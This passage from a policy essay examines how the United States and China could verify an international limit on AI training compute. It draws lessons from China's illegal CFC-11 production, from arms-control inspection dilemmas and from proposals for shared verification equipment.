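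A company could also hide work in declared data centres, because sensors outside the chips give only approximate readings. With a 10 percent margin of error, a company that declared 500,000 chips might use 50,000 of them for something else unnoticed, and those 50,000 could break the 10²⁶ limit in 58 days.

### Illegal CFC-11 from eastern China

Inspectors who found a secret data centre in China would still have to work out whether the government knew about it. Governments faced a similar question when an environmental treaty failed to stop Chinese companies from making a banned gas.

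CFC-11, once common in refrigerators and insulating foam, destroys the ozone layer. The Montreal Protocol required countries to stop producing it by 2010, and China announced that it had stopped in 2007. But from 2013 the amount in the atmosphere fell more slowly than scientists expected. In May 2018 researchers from NOAA, the American agency that studies the oceans and atmosphere, and several universities reported that someone was probably making it again.

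Two networks measure CFC-11 at 13 remote sites around the world, enough to estimate global emissions but not to show where they come from. To find the sources, researchers used stations in South Korea and Japan, downwind of China. When polluted air arrived, they used wind data to trace it back, mostly to the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. Meanwhile, EIA, a non-profit group of environmental investigators, obtained evidence that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces were using CFC-11 to make foam.

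China's delegates at a treaty meeting that July called the group's accusations "baseless", but Beijing still investigated them. Reuters (2018) reported that the environment ministry was sending out inspectors and asking local authorities to run their own checks. *China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) reports that by November China had inspected 1,172 companies, found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and admitted that its monitoring system was "extremely weak".

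UNEP's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019) gives Beijing's own account. Officials destroyed two secret workshops in 2018, one behind a seafood processing plant, and a third in 2019. They gave provincial inspectors portable detectors and ordered factories to install meters that track carbon tetrachloride, the main raw material for CFC-11. Ten chemical companies offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for reports of illegal activity.

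Emissions then fell. NOAA (2021) gives these estimates, in thousands of tonnes a year:

| | World | Eastern China |
|---|---|---|
| Before the breach, 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| During the breach, from 2014 | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

The fall in emissions is convincing because stations outside China measured it. Official enforcement figures would have been much weaker evidence. The workshops destroyed in 2018 held about 30 tonnes of CFC-11, while eastern China's emissions had risen by roughly 7,000 tonnes a year. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019) quotes an association that insisted, as late as May 2019, that significant use of CFC-11 in China was "impossible".

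It is less certain how much of the fall Beijing caused. Park, Prinn and Rigby (2021), in *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China*, say only that the fall there was "perhaps" due to action by Chinese industry and government. They found that emissions of two related chemicals began to fall one to two years before those of CFC-11, so some producers may have stopped before the scandal broke. Eastern China also accounted for only about 60 percent of the global decline, and gaps in monitoring have kept scientists from identifying the other sources.

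Yang attributes the breach to the fragmentation of the foam industry. Officials often inspect the approximately 50 licensed companies that make ozone-depleting chemicals in China. But the foam industry consists of many small firms that are expensive to inspect, and regulators did not expect them to return to a banned gas. The firms had a motive to do so because the legal substitute had become scarce and expensive, as Feng reports in *Ozone-depleting substances test China's commitment to global treaty*.

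None of this evidence suggests that Beijing ordered the production, though some local officials may have known about it. An observer who thought Beijing controlled every firm would have accused China of deliberately breaking the treaty, while one who trusted its official reports would have seen no problem.

### Designing checks for the China that exists

A negotiator who believes that Beijing controls every company might accept an agreement that relies on a Chinese ministry to certify that nobody has broken the limit. Even acting in good faith, the ministry could be wrong, as China's official reports on CFC-11 were, because it would depend on information from provinces and companies. That information could be as patchy as the records that reach the central social credit databases. A better agreement would let inspectors compare the ministry's figures with records from individual data centres,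 cloud firms and chip makers.

The same negotiator might treat any breach as cheating by the state. If ten companies could break the limit and each had a 1 percent chance of doing so each year, the chance of at least one breach in a year would be about 10 percent. With 200 such companies it would be 87 percent, even if Beijing wanted all of them to comply. As chips improve and more companies can break the limit, a single breach becomes weaker evidence that the government is cheating.

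Baker and colleagues suggest judging a government by whether it reports breaches on its own territory, since it should usually notice them before foreigners do. Its silence could then indicate that it was complicit. The CFC-11 case shows the danger of this rule, because foreign scientists noticed the problem first. A fairer test would be what the government does after someone alerts it. The agreement could set a deadline for investigating a suspicious site and shutting down illegal work, and let foreign inspectors confirm the result.

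This leniency should not go too far. Small foam makers could hide from Beijing much more easily than a company with 100,000 AI chips could. If inspectors found a secret site with that many chips, they could reasonably suspect that the state was involved, particularly if the site drew its power from a state-owned grid.

Someone who thinks China has no working AI rules would make different mistakes. They might overlook the internet regulator's files on generative models, which could help inspectors identify the companies able to train large ones. They might also demand that foreigners do all the inspections, which would be expensive and far harder for Beijing to accept. In the CFC-11 case, foreign stations detected the emissions, but Chinese inspectors had to find and close the workshops.

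The regulator's files are a useful list of places to start looking, but they may not mention models that a laboratory uses only internally, and they don't show how much compute anyone has used.

### Designing checks for the United States

Chinese negotiators could misread the United States in the same ways. If they thought of it as a single actor, they might accept a president's promise as binding on American laboratories. But a later president can withdraw that promise. Trump, for example, withdrew Biden's requirement that companies report their largest models, so Chinese officials can no longer count on those reports as evidence.

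The Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls, has more experience tracking AI chips than any other federal agency. Avellar and Grunewald describe it as underfunded and dependent on outdated technology. Its export filings record what companies have shipped abroad. They do not show which chips are in a given building today, or cover chips that American companies install at home. The United States would probably need a new law to create a full register of chips and require private companies to admit foreign inspectors.

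Some American states have passed AI safety laws, but a Chinese official who heard Trump dismiss the idea of new safety rules might conclude that America has no AI rules worth using. Reports that companies file under state law could help inspectors, though differences between states' rules could leave gaps.

A rival can easily read too much or too little into companies' own safety policies. These policies are promises rather than laws, and Baker and colleagues list cases in which leading American companies fell short of them. But the companies keep detailed records of their training, and at least one has tried a method that an agreement could use. Anthropic has worked with Britain's AI Security Institute on a pilot that used secure chips to test AI confidentially.

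If a foreign government accused an American company of breaching an AI agreement, the same question would arise as in the CFC-11 case. Washington might not have known about the breach, and Beijing would have to decide whether to believe that it hadn't known.

### When inspections reveal too much

Inspections can fail even when both governments want them to succeed. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the main obstacle to arms control is that inspectors may also learn things that would help their own country in a conflict. They consider cheating itself a lesser obstacle because a state can always prove it is complying by letting in enough inspectors.

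Inspections must therefore reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that the inspecting state would gain more by exploiting what it has learned than by keeping the agreement. Sometimes no level of inspection meets both conditions.

Suppose China would not risk cheating if inspectors had at least a 60 percent chance of catching it, but considers any inspections with more than a 50 percent chance too revealing. Then no agreement is possible. If better equipment raised the chance of detection that China could safely accept to 70 percent, anything between 60 and 70 percent would work. But if American officials overestimated China's desire to cheat and insisted on 80 percent, their misperception would prevent a workable agreement.

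Coe and Vaynman's clearest example is Iraq. By 1996 Saddam Hussein had suspended his programmes to build weapons of mass destruction, though he planned to resume them once sanctions ended. He still obstructed inspectors because he feared that the United States would use what they learned to overthrow him. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was skilled at concealment, so the lack of evidence did not reassure them, and in 2003 the United States invaded to remove weapons that did not exist.

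The argument also explains why governments have often limited things they could count from a distance. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships, which spies could easily observe, but not armies or aircraft. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor without entering the other's territory. Coe and Vaynman chose these cases themselves, and other scholars give more weight to domestic politics, but the pattern holds across very different periods.

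In AI inspections, the risk of exposing secrets depends on what inspectors examine. Counting chips or reading a power meter reveals little about how a model works, while inspecting the training code reveals much more. The greatest danger is the theft of a model's weights, the final values of its parameters, because unlike a missile, they can be copied, and anyone with a copy has the whole model. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) proposes putting inspectors inside some training sites to check that the code uses only approved techniques, which rival governments would not easily accept.

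AI's many uses make verification harder. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) note in *Dual Use Deception* that states want to restrain military competition without giving up valuable civilian technology. The same data centre might train a medical model one day and a hacking model the next. Inspectors might need to look closely to tell them apart, which would expose the medical company's secrets too.

Baker and colleagues propose using computers that both sides have checked, kept in a room that both control. The company would load its model, the inspectors would load their test, and only a result such as "pass" or "fail" would leave the room. If this worked, it would greatly reduce the conflict between transparency and security. But each side would need to be confident that the other had not tampered with the equipment, and nobody has yet built such a system for rival states.

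Chinese companies may have another reason to refuse a chip count, since some may hold chips smuggled in despite American export controls. A count would show Washington which chips these were, and perhaps how they got there, even if the companies had never broken the training limit. Avellar and Grunewald recommend developing these checks for export enforcement first and using them for international agreements later. Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that inspectors were also looking for smuggled chips. Washington might have to promise in the agreement not to use the inspectors' findings to enforce its export controls.

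China might refuse inspections because it was breaking the limit, but it would have reasons to keep inspectors out even if it were obeying it. American officials could easily mistake such a refusal for proof of cheating, as they did with Iraq. Offering a less intrusive check could help them tell the difference, because a government worried only about its secrets should be more willing to accept one than a government that was breaking the limit.

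### Whether verification can replace trust

Coe and Vaynman write that with enough monitoring "there is no need for trust", because the other side would detect cheating at once and respond. In the game theory payoff example, reliable inspectors likewise made restraint worthwhile even for a fairly suspicious government.

Verification can make some judgments about a rival unnecessary. If sensors and records account for everything a Chinese company's declared chips did last month, American officials don't have to decide whether its executives are honest or whether Xi really fears losing control of AI. They also don't have to agree with Beijing about censorship, Taiwan or who should lead the world in technology.

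But the claim that trust becomes unnecessary comes from a model in which the only thing one side can hide is whether it is cheating. Both sides already know how much the rival would gain by cheating, how likely inspectors are to catch it, and how much the inspections would reveal. Real governments have to estimate all three, and misperceptions can affect every estimate.

Those estimates determine where inspectors look and how much access they demand. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they did not work out how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement. To check it, each government would need an accurate picture of the other's companies, regulators and local authorities. Without that, inspectors could measure the declared data centres perfectly but never visit the company they most needed to inspect.

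Verification also does not determine what happens after a breach. A government will be deterred only if it believes its rival would notice and respond. The rival has to judge whether the breach was an accident, the act of a rogue company or part of a state programme, and a sensor can show that chips did forbidden work but not who ordered it.

Some of the remaining uncertainty concerns the measuring equipment, and the two countries could reduce it before signing an agreement. In a trial like the 1988 nuclear test experiment, each could run a modest training job of known size while the other tried to measure it from outside. If the estimates were off by a factor of two, negotiators would know not to rely on them to enforce a limit that companies could exceed by 10 percent. The trial would not help them find undeclared sites, so each government would still have to depend on its own knowledge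 of the other country for that.
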